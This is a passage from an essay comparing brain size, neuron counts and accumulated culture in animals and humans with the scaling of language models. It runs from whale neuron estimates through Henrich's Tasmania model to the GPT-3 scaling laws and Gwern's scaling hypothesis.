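| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | no count | 37.2 billion (stereology) or about 3 billion (predicted) |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high figures on undersampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in about a dozen of more than 3,000 slices. The pilot whale study counted about 200 per brain, so each neuron counted represents nearly 190 million in the total. Counting so few cells makes an estimate less precise, but doesn't by itself make it too high. The chance error on 200 randomly chosen cells is only about 7%, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales were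 between 29 and 46 billion neurons, so a tenfold disagreement must come from a systematic fault in one of the methods.

Stereology could have overcounted if the frames landed too often in dense parts of the cortex. The fractionator could have undercounted, because not every type of neuron carries the NeuN marker and the method counts any unmarked nucleus as a non-neuronal cell. Ten billion missed neurons would be easy to overlook among the minke cortex's 133 billion non-neuronal cells. The trend across other non-primate mammals supports the low count, since it predicts a very similar 3.4 billion neurons. An older count through the whole thickness of a fin whale's cortex found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, which is between the fractionator's 2,400 for the minke and the roughly 11,000 that stereology implies.

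The low count seems more likely to be right, though it comes from a single whale and from a team that includes the author of the theory at stake. Even then, equal numbers of neurons may not mean equal ability, because minke whale neurons have fewer branches than giraffe neurons and probably receive less information each.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Among primates, neuron counts give much more support to the idea that scale matters. As rodent brains gain neurons, the neurons also get larger, so brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.55. In primates the neurons stay about the same size, and the power is only 1.06. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times heavier and a primate brain about 11 times heavier. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 75 grams, but the monkey has more than twice as many neurons in total and about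 four times as many in the cortex.

Herculano-Houzel used the scaling rule for other primates to predict that a 1.5-kilogram primate brain would have 93 billion neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, so she describes it as a linearly scaled-up primate brain. A rodent brain of the same weight would have 12 billion neurons, and a rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to have as many as we do. The human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but contains 19% of its neurons, about the same share of neurons as in other mammals.

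By neuron count, the human brain is a larger version of an existing primate design, much like a larger model trained with the same architecture. This supports scaling because it removes a rival explanation, that human intelligence might come from having an unusual number of neurons for a primate brain of that size, or an unusual share of them in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel suggests that the benefit could grow faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that abilities might appear once a brain passes some threshold. The counts can't confirm either possibility.

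The fit is also looser in the cortex, supposedly the part that matters most, where the same rule predicts 25 billion neurons and the count was 16 billion. A neuron count also doesn't show how the neurons connect. Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo found in 2013 that the pattern most closely tied to overall brain size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in brain structure among primate species. Great apes and humans also stood out for the expansion of particular regions, including the wiring of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser that she sees no conflict, since a region can expand and still follow the primate rule for how many neurons fit into a given mass. That seems correct, but it means that a scaled-up primate brain could also be wired differently from a smaller one.

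### Extinct humans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Their brains were on average about 1,400 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, at least as large as those of people today. They hunted large animals, made glue from birch bark and buried some of their dead. However, their toolkits changed slowly over hundreds of thousands of years, and they died out while *Homo sapiens* survived.

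Neanderthal brains may have been organized differently from ours. Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar argued in 2013 that Neanderthals, with their large eyes and heavy bodies, used more of the brain for vision and body control, leaving less for social life. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern human version of a gene called TKTL1 leads to more neurons in developing brain tissue than the Neanderthal version does. Other researchers replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version, which makes it a doubtful explanation for a difference between the species. Nobody can count a Neanderthal's neurons, so someone who thinks size explains intelligence can always argue that Neanderthals had fewer neurons than modern humans.

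This is harder to say about our own species. Simon Neubauer and colleagues (2018) measured the insides of fossil skulls and found that *Homo sapiens* already had brains of present-day size 300,000 years ago. Brain shape kept changing and reached its modern, rounder form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Brain organisation may therefore have changed after brains had stopped getting bigger. But even the later date is tens of thousands of years before farming or writing.

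*Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, suggests that a small brain can be enough to make stone tools. Its brain was around 420 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's. Archaeologists found its bones in a cave in 2003, in the same layers as flaked stone tools and the remains of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of the elephant, some with cut marks. Several researchers first suspected that the best-preserved skeleton was a modern human with a growth disorder. That became difficult to defend after excavators elsewhere on Flores found similarly small jaws and teeth about 700,000 years old. The evidence that *floresiensis* made the tools is circumstantial but good, because the bones are 60,000 to 100,000 years old and no other human species is known from the island at that time.

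Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, but nobody has seen wild ones deliberately strike sharp flakes to use for cutting. So two brains of about the same size seem to have supported different skills, presumably because they were organised differently or their owners had learned different things. But the tools are simple flakes, of a kind that earlier humans had been making for more than two million years, and they aren't good evidence that a chimpanzee-sized brain can do everything a large one can.

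Human brains may have shrunk since the Ice Age. In 1988 Maciej Henneberg reported that skull capacity had fallen by about a tenth over roughly the last 10,000 years. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the drop to around 3,000 years ago and suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once societies stored and shared knowledge. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decline. They objected that the sample was too uneven to date a change, because more than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years. DeSilva's group replied that brains had shrunk and that the open questions were when and why. Smaller bodies could account for part of any decline. Nobody has found that brains grew while people were inventing farming, writing and science.

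### Brain volume and test scores among living people

Living people can be studied in far larger samples and given the same tests. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies that measured brain volume with scanners and intelligence with standard tests. Across 148 samples with more than 8,000 people, the correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A meta-analysis a decade earlier had found 0.33. According to *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, part of the difference may reflect publication bias, the tendency of researchers to report strong correlations more often than weak ones. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues tried many defensible ways of combining studies covering more than 26,000 people, and most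 gave correlations in the mid-0.20s.

In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues avoided publication bias by registering their analysis in advance. They studied 13,608 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and controlled for factors including height, social background and ancestry. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test.

A straight-line prediction from brain volume accounts for a share of the variation in scores equal to the correlation squared, which is 5.8% for a correlation of 0.24 and 3.6% for 0.19. At a correlation of 0.24, knowing someone's brain volume reduces the typical error in guessing their IQ from 15 points, the scale's standard deviation, to 14.6. Of two people chosen at random, the one with the larger brain has about a 58% chance of having the higher score.

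The UK Biobank test takes two minutes, so its scores are noisy, which weakens the measured correlation. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four different tests into one measure, and in 18,426 people the correlation rose to 0.276, or 7.6% of the variation. A reanalysis of the earlier studies, using only healthy adults and the best tests, found a correlation of 0.39, which is still only 15% of the variation. Men also have considerably larger brains than women on average, but there is little or no difference in mean intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* attributes this to other features of the brain that compensate for the difference in size.

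Still, the correlation is probably not just a side effect of family background, and a larger brain seems to help a little. Early comparisons of siblings found no tendency for the one with the larger brain to score higher, but they had fewer than 100 participants. James Lee and colleagues (2019) studied about 1,000 people and did find this tendency, with a correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error.

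These results can't show what a much larger change in size would do, because healthy adults' brains differ so little. Among people of the same sex, the standard deviation is roughly 120 cubic centimetres. A chimpanzee's brain is about 1,000 cubic centimetres smaller than ours, or eight standard deviations. If IQ fell by 3.6 points for each standard deviation across that whole range, a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would score about 70. Many people with that score talk, read and hold jobs, which no chimpanzee does. Either size matters much more over a wide range than it does among living people, or much of the gap between the species has another cause.

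### The threefold increase

People who stress size can accept nearly all of this and still say that brain mass was always a crude stand-in for neurons, and that the number of cortical neurons predicts ability much better. That number explains why a monkey outperforms a capybara with a heavier brain, and it may have answered one objection based on birds. Mortensen's group argued that birds use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors with far fewer neurons than mammals. Two years later, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted 1.2 billion neurons in the part of a raven's brain that corresponds to the cortex, not far below the macaque's count. But this defence would be seriously weakened if the high count for pilot whales were correct.

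They can also point out that the human brain has roughly tripled in size since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, which probably had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's. An adult brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Herculano-Houzel argues that our ancestors could get enough energy for so many neurons only after they began to cook, because the body extracts more energy from cooked food. Over two million years, natural selection would hardly have kept enlarging an organ that uses so much energy if the extra size brought no advantage. But a larger brain may mainly have helped people learn from one another, rather than reason better on their own.

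The step from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to ten trillion is about 3.6-fold, similar to the 3.3-fold step in brain mass from chimpanzees to people. This is the most encouraging comparison biology offers for the claim about ten trillion parameters, since it shows that a modest increase in size can accompany an enormous change in ability. But as the brain grew, some regions expanded more than others, childhood became longer, and at some point our ancestors began to talk. No species got the extra neurons without these other changes, so the comparison can't show what tripling a network's size does by itself. People 300,000 years ago already had brains of modern size but, as far as anyone knows, no arithmetic.

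## Tasmania, and children compared with apes: time and accumulated culture

Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and modern science about 400 years ago. If people have had brains as large as today's for 300,000 years, they lived without farming for 96% of that time and without writing for 98%.

The brain's wiring may have improved later, since skulls kept getting rounder until perhaps 35,000 years ago. But people invented farming independently in several places, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea and Mexico. The ancestors of New Guineans and Middle Easterners separated roughly 50,000 years ago. Unless the same improvement happened twice, their common ancestors already had brains capable of farming, yet nobody farmed for about another 40,000 years.

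Climate probably explains part of the delay. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the ice-age climate was too dry and changeable for farming, and the air too low in carbon dioxide. But the climate had been fairly stable for some 6,000 years before people invented writing, and for more than 11,000 years before modern science. Both also depended on earlier inventions. Writing in Mesopotamia, for instance, grew out of accounts of grain and livestock, which people without farms had little reason to keep.

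### Knowledge that no one person could invent

Cumulative culture develops when people change what they learned from others and the group keeps the changes. Researchers call this "ratcheting" because little is lost, according to *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites*.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is a leading defender of the view that human ability rests mainly on accumulated culture. In *The Secret of Our Success*, he argues that people can live in so many habitats because of the tools and institutions built up through culture, and that individual cleverness matters much less (summarised in Clarke and Heyes, 2016, *The swashbuckling anthropologist*).

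One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in inland Australia in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers ate it too, but probably without the full preparation, which limits an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and both died. A companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were also exhausted, so nardoo may not have been the only cause, but having large brains wasn't enough for them to work out how to prepare it.

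### Two-year-olds and apes

If a larger brain made its owner better at everything, people should outperform apes on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from reading or schoolwork.

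Each child and ape did the same 16 tasks over several days. In the physical tasks they had to follow a hidden reward as its container moved, choose the larger of two amounts, or use a noise to work out where food was. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching a demonstration. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
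|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical tasks. On the task of pulling in a reward with a stick, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. But the children did far better at learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these early skills to acquire most of their other skills. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

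A child of two and a half already has a brain well over twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, so the tie counts against the view that a larger brain improves every ability. However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had caught up with them in a quarter of the time, with brains that were still maturing. Catching up that quickly could itself be an advantage of a larger brain.

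Guessing may also have hidden some differences between species, because it pulls their scores together. 90% of the physical tasks could be answered correctly by guessing, but only a third of the social ones. The children also had the advantage of being tested by their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that this mattered, and that the children were shyer than the apes.

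They take another objection more seriously. The children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes and tools. Perhaps a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's intentions, sets people apart. If so, the ability behind social learning would also help with physical problems, and the line between social and general intelligence would be less clear.

### Building on a solution

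Cumulative culture requires learning a technique from others and then improving it. Lewis Dean and colleagues tested the second step in 2012 with groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes their puzzle box, which gave better rewards for longer sequences of actions, so a group could start with an easy solution and build on it.

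The more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or capuchins. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the children often imitated, taught and shared with one another, which the researchers didn't see in the other species. Dean's group suggested that these social abilities together made cumulative culture possible. The reverse could also be true. Once a group had skills that were hard to work out alone, teaching them would have become more valuable, and evolution might then have favoured good teachers and pupils.

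Apes also seem reluctant to replace a method that works, even when they are able to improve it. In a 2016 experiment, researchers trained chimpanzees to get a token out of a box by a slow method and then let them watch another chimpanzee use a faster one. According to *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, only a few switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those with a skilled chimpanzee to watch switched, and many later combined parts of the methods they knew.

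Davis, Rawlings and colleagues gave 167 American children aged three to five a similar choice (*Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, 2022). Most of those who had first learned an inefficient method switched when they saw a better one. But 85% of those who switched went back to the old method later, so even children don't reliably keep improvements when they act alone.

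### Chimpanzees and bumblebees

Until recently, many researchers thought that only people could learn from others what they couldn't have worked out for themselves. Two experiments published in March 2024 contradicted this. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, and none opened it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group to open it, and 14 others learned the skill.

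Alice Bridges and colleagues found something similar in bumblebees. A bee had to push one tab before it could push a second one and reach sugar water. Untrained bees failed even when given many days, and the researchers could train bees to demonstrate the task only by temporarily rewarding the first step too. Five of the fifteen bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned both steps without any reward for the first. A bumblebee has roughly a million neurons, so this kind of learning doesn't require a large brain.

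In both experiments, though, people invented the techniques and taught them to the demonstrators. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes evidence from the wild, where some communities have elaborate local techniques for cracking nuts or extracting honey from underground nests. These techniques look like additions to simpler skills, but nobody watched them accumulate. Later in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues strengthened the case for accumulation by comparing chimpanzees' genes with their tools. Populations that shared the most complex sets of tools tended to have genetic links from past migration, as one would expect if migrants had brought the techniques with them.

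If chimpanzees have some cumulative culture, people may differ mainly in how far theirs can develop. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that only human culture is open-ended. Animal traditions may improve for a few steps and then stop, while people keep combining old ideas into new ones and can use a tool to make a better tool. Language presumably helps, because it lets people pass on plans with many stages or describe things that aren't present.

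### Henrich's model of skill and population

Groups can also lose knowledge. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) built a mathematical model in which a group's skill depends on how many people learn from one another and how hard the skill is to copy. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so any differences in skill come from those two factors.

*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) illustrates the model with an imagined archery grandmaster who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices. Most of the novices score between 20 and 40, but the best one teaches the next class. With the spread of results that Henrich assumes, the best of 1,000 novices should score about 180, so the next class has a better teacher. In a class of ten, the best should score only about 88, so the next class has a much worse teacher.

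The general formula starts from the Price equation, which splits a change in a population's average into two parts, one due to whom people copy and the other to their errors in copying. Everyone in the model copies the most skilled person, so the first part is the gap between that person and the average. Henrich assumes that skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The expected gap is then β ln N, where β measures how widely skills vary, N is the number of learners, and ln is the natural logarithm. The gap grows with N because the most skilled person in a larger group is likely to be more skilled.

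The second part is the loss in copying. The most common result is that a learner ends up below the expert by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Because a few learners do much better, the average learner falls short by slightly less, α − βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. Adding the gain and the loss gives

change in average skill = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

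Skill grows from one generation to the next only if this is above zero, which means that

N > e^(α/β − ε)

In the archery example, α is 120 and β is 20, so α/β is 6 and the threshold is about 230 learners. For a harder skill with α/β = 9, the threshold is e^8.42, or about 4,550. That is slightly more than the 4,000 people who, by one estimate, lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich counts only about 1,000 of them as learners, or 800 without older people, because he leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts. With 1,000 learners, the average level of the harder skill would fall by about 1.5β per generation.

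Group size has a fairly weak effect in the model because it enters as a logarithm. A thousand learners can maintain skills with α/β up to about 7.5, compared with 9 for 4,550 learners, so losing more than three-quarters of the learners lowers the hardest sustainable skill by only a sixth. Better learning has a large effect. If people copied accurately enough to reduce α/β from 9 to 8, the number of learners needed to maintain the skill would drop from 4,550 to about 1,670. So although Henrich uses the model to explain differences between groups with equal brains, it also allows differences in brains to matter a lot.

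### What happened in Tasmania

People were living in Tasmania by about 41,600 years ago, judging from charcoal described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Uncover the Oldest Record of Humans Using Fire in Tasmania*. They could walk there from mainland Australia until rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. According to Henrich, Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

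Excavations suggest that some skills disappeared after the separation. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished soon afterwards, while stone tools improved slightly. Henrich's model can explain both changes, because a smaller pool of learners may still be large enough to improve an easy skill while a difficult one declines.

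Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, rejects the idea of a harmful loss and argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. Learning a skill takes time, so people may reasonably drop one when they change how they get their food. Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and hunted many of the same kinds of animals. The Yahgan and Ona had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn capes. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with peoples to the north.

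Henrich also compared the most complex food-getting tools of Tasmania and other foraging societies by counting their parts. Groups in colder places generally had more complex tools, and temperature accounted for half of the variation. Based on its temperature, Tasmania should have scored about 27, but it scored 7. The Tiwi, who lived on islands north of Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 instead of about 15. The people of Groote Eylandt, another northern island, had contact with the mainland and scored almost exactly as predicted.

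This pattern fits the theory, but Henrich devised the measure during the dispute with Read. The Andaman Islanders, in the Bay of Bengal, scored higher than their temperature predicted. Henrich suggests contact with mainland Asia could explain this, but admits there is little historical evidence for it. Read replied in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that the mathematics was sound but Henrich had applied it using an invalid assumption.

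Vaesen, Collard and colleagues disputed the evidence of loss in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Someone could make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If the model were right, they should have lost these skills first.

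Fishing is no longer a reliable example either. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but some of the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals people had butchered. Henrich accepts that Tasmanians may never have fished much and says the model doesn't depend on whether they did. A review in Inside Story says later research has shown that the islanders' trade, religion and land management were complex. A short list of tools was therefore a poor measure of what they knew.

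Vaesen and colleagues also object that learners in small societies mostly copy their parents, not the best expert. If everyone did so, population size would make no difference to skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in a reply that year, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the 2004 paper had already allowed for this. If only some learners copy the expert, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. That result assumes children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners, the threshold is higher, though it only about doubles when half the learners copy the expert. The two sides also disagree about how people learn in practice. Henrich's group cites studies in which foragers first learned from their parents and later updated their skills by watching someone more successful.

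Broader comparisons haven't settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations for complex tools, such as unreliable food supplies. Two of these studies, one of ten Pacific island groups and another of 45 small farming and herding societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools, but the other six didn't. Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours, whereas the theory is about everyone who shares knowledge. This is a fair objection, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows exactly who learned from whom in the past.

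Laboratory experiments avoid this problem. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people play a computer game in which they designed arrowheads and fishing nets after seeing a demonstration. Larger groups were better at keeping the more complex design. This supports the idea that group size affects whether complex skills survive, but it can't establish that this happened in Tasmania over thousands of years.

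A similar loss in Greenland is better documented. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inughuit, an isolated Inuit people in the northwest. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, though both would have been very useful. They learned again in the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. Neither their brains nor their surroundings had changed, so the difference was whether they had someone to learn from. This doesn't confirm Henrich's formula, since the sudden death of experts can destroy a skill in a population of any size.

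### How brains and culture could enlarge each other

Culture isn't enough without a human brain either. Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son in the 1930s, and Gua never learned to speak. Another couple later spent years teaching a chimpanzee called Viki to speak, but she learned only about four words. Chimpanzees' vocal anatomy and limited vocal control partly explain this, but chimpanzees that learned sign language didn't develop anything like human grammar.

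According to the cultural brain hypothesis, brains and culture drive each other's evolution. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a computer simulation. In their model, a larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive, but it also needs more energy. Animals can work things out alone or learn from others. As a group's knowledge grows, a larger brain becomes more useful, and larger brains then let the group know still more.

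In the simulation, this cycle took off only under a narrow range of conditions, including very accurate copying, which may be why only one species has gone so far. The model assumes that a larger brain can hold more knowledge, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. It does show that brain growth and culture are partly compatible explanations, since the threefold growth of the human brain could have been essential mainly because it made people better learners.

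The hypothesis also has to explain why culture grew fastest long after brains had stopped growing. Brains could not keep growing indefinitely, because a larger head makes birth more dangerous and a larger brain needs more energy. But a group can know more without any one person knowing more, if its members specialise. A potter and a boat-builder together have more skills than either could master alone, and writing lets people keep knowledge that nobody has memorised.

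Deaf children in Nicaragua provide a recent example of people creating something complex together. Before the late 1970s, most had no shared sign language and used gestures they had invented at home. When new schools brought them together, they began to develop a common language. Ann Senghas and colleagues found that children who joined later used more systematic grammar than those who started it. The children didn't learn this language from adults, so their brains must have contributed a great deal, but it took several groups of children to build it.

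### The long human childhood

The simulation also predicts that species that depend on learning from others will have longer childhoods. A newborn baby has nearly all the cortical neurons it will ever have and a brain about the size of an adult chimpanzee's, yet it can do almost nothing for itself. Herrmann and colleagues note that in *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, the brain grew at a pace closer to a chimpanzee's. They take this as a sign that the modern human way of learning from others had probably not yet evolved.

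Children's brains also use a lot of energy. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at about age five, the brain uses roughly two-thirds as much energy as the whole body needs at rest. The body grows unusually slowly at this age, perhaps because the brain takes so much. Chimpanzees largely feed themselves from around age five, but Hillard Kaplan and colleagues calculated in 2000 that children in hunter-gatherer societies typically eat more than they produce until their late teens.

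Some skills, such as hunting, take even longer to learn. Jeremy Koster and colleagues combined about 23,000 records of hunting trips from 40 places and found in 2020 that hunters were most successful at around 33, years after they reached their full strength. Learning probably explains much of the delay.

But children may not need all those years to learn how to get food. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe tested this among the Hadza of Tanzania by comparing people who had grown up in the bush with people who had spent years at boarding school. Those who had missed years of practice were no worse at digging up tubers or at archery. Childhood may be long partly because it delays the need to feed a large body, with learning as an added benefit. Still, neither test measured harder skills such as tracking an animal, or knowledge of plants, stories and other people.

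As culture accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their most important work rose by about six years during the twentieth century. He attributes the rise largely to longer training.

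## GPT-3 and the extrapolations of 2020

AI developers can enlarge a language model while changing little else, which biologists can't do with an animal's brain. In 2020 OpenAI trained eight models of the same basic design on the same amount of text, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. Performance improved so regularly with size that people began to extend the trend and ask what a model with trillions of parameters could do.

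GPT-3 is far behind the models of 2026, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. It worked in much the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but it was capable of few-shot learning. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). For example, a user can type ten English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then an eleventh sentence on its own, and GPT-3 will continue with a translation without any change to its parameters. Before GPT-3, developers who wanted a model to do a new task usually had to train it further on thousands of examples.

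Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave GPT-3 10 to 100 examples of a task. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 85 out of 100, compared with 55 for GPT-2. It answered 71% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA from memory. It added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while the next-largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, hardly ever got them right. But it did badly on ANLI, a test of judging whether a statement follows from a short text, with questions that people wrote to fool language models.

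The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI also increased the training text from 40 to 570 gigabytes. The eight models of 2020 are better evidence, since OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens. Their average score across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with size, and faster when the prompt included examples. However, training compute grew along with size, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

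*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants at a workshop on GPT-3 expected the improvement to continue in much larger models and had a formula to support this expectation.

### The formula and its limit

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described how loss depends on a model's size, its training text and its training compute. They had trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters and as much text and training as it can use, they found that

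L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10^11 parameters. Dividing 8.8 × 10^13 by this gives about 503, and 503^0.076 is about 1.60. For ten trillion parameters, the same division gives 8.8, and 8.8^0.076 is about 1.18. These losses are in nats because they use natural logarithms, as in the earlier example of "bread and butter". A model that always gave the correct token a probability of e^−1.60, or 20%, would have a loss of 1.60.

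| Parameters | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Equivalent probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 2.30 | 10% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 1.60 | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 25% |
| 10 trillion | 1.18 | 31% |
| 100 trillion | 0.99 | 37% |

Each tenfold increase in size lowers the predicted loss by about 16%, but no point on the formula's curve corresponds to human-level ability. The predicted loss is exactly 1 at 88 trillion parameters. That size has no special significance, because it depends on how the developers split text into tokens.

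Kaplan and colleagues also explained why the trends had to break down. Their results implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text, and that the loss should then fall by 11%. But they had also measured how loss depends on the amount of text, and by that formula twice as much text allows a fall of only about 6%. After enough tenfold increases in compute, the loss predicted from compute would be lower than the amount of text allows.

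The two predictions meet at around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to fail at or before this point, though they thought their estimate of its location could be off by a factor of ten either way. Ten trillion parameters is at the top of that range, and the predicted loss of 1.18 is far below 1.7. Forecasts for a model of that size therefore relied on the formula where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

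They also tentatively suggested that 1.7 might be roughly the entropy of text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect reader because a writer could have continued in many ways. If so, no model of any size could reach 1.18. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that the advice to spend most extra compute on size was wrong and that models needed much more text.

A low loss did not equal intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to check whether lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks. They also thought a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, so their formula was compatible with either a dramatic or a small improvement at ten trillion parameters.

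### Hinton's joke and Gwern's hypothesis

Geoffrey Hinton joked in response to GPT-3 that extrapolating its performance suggests "the answer to life, the universe and everything is just 4.398 trillion parameters". The number is 2^42, a reference to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer calculates that the answer is 42. Hinton did not base the figure on an estimate of intelligence.

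Gwern Branwen quotes the joke in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* and makes a serious case for scale. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, once developers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger versions on enough varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. Gwern compares this with the idea that a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Under a weaker version, which he attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before scaling it up.

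Gwern argues from what a model must learn to predict text. It first learns how common each letter is, then words, then grammar. What it learns later lowers the loss by less and less. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, would save less than 0.02 bits per character. By Gwern's figures, people need about 0.7 bits per character, and models still needed over 0.4 bits more. That gap includes cases where prediction requires reasoning, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died earlier in a story can still speak. Gwern concludes that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand.

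But this doesn't show that training will ever get a model that far. Gwern had long worried that the last lessons might require more text than exists, or that a model might fill up with facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 made Gwern more confident because its results were still on the trend at more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. In a follow-up two years later, Gwern recalled that most others had at first been disappointed by moderate gains from such an expensive model.

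In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern also thought that models with trillions of parameters would be affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each, and judged by eye from GPT-3's graphs that many benchmarks "would fall by 10t parameters". The example was WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. In one question, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and the model must work out who "he" is. Solving such questions is useful evidence of common sense, but it falls far short of AGI. Gwern was also writing about dense models, and dismissed comparisons with mixture-of-experts models, arguing that many of their parameters do little.

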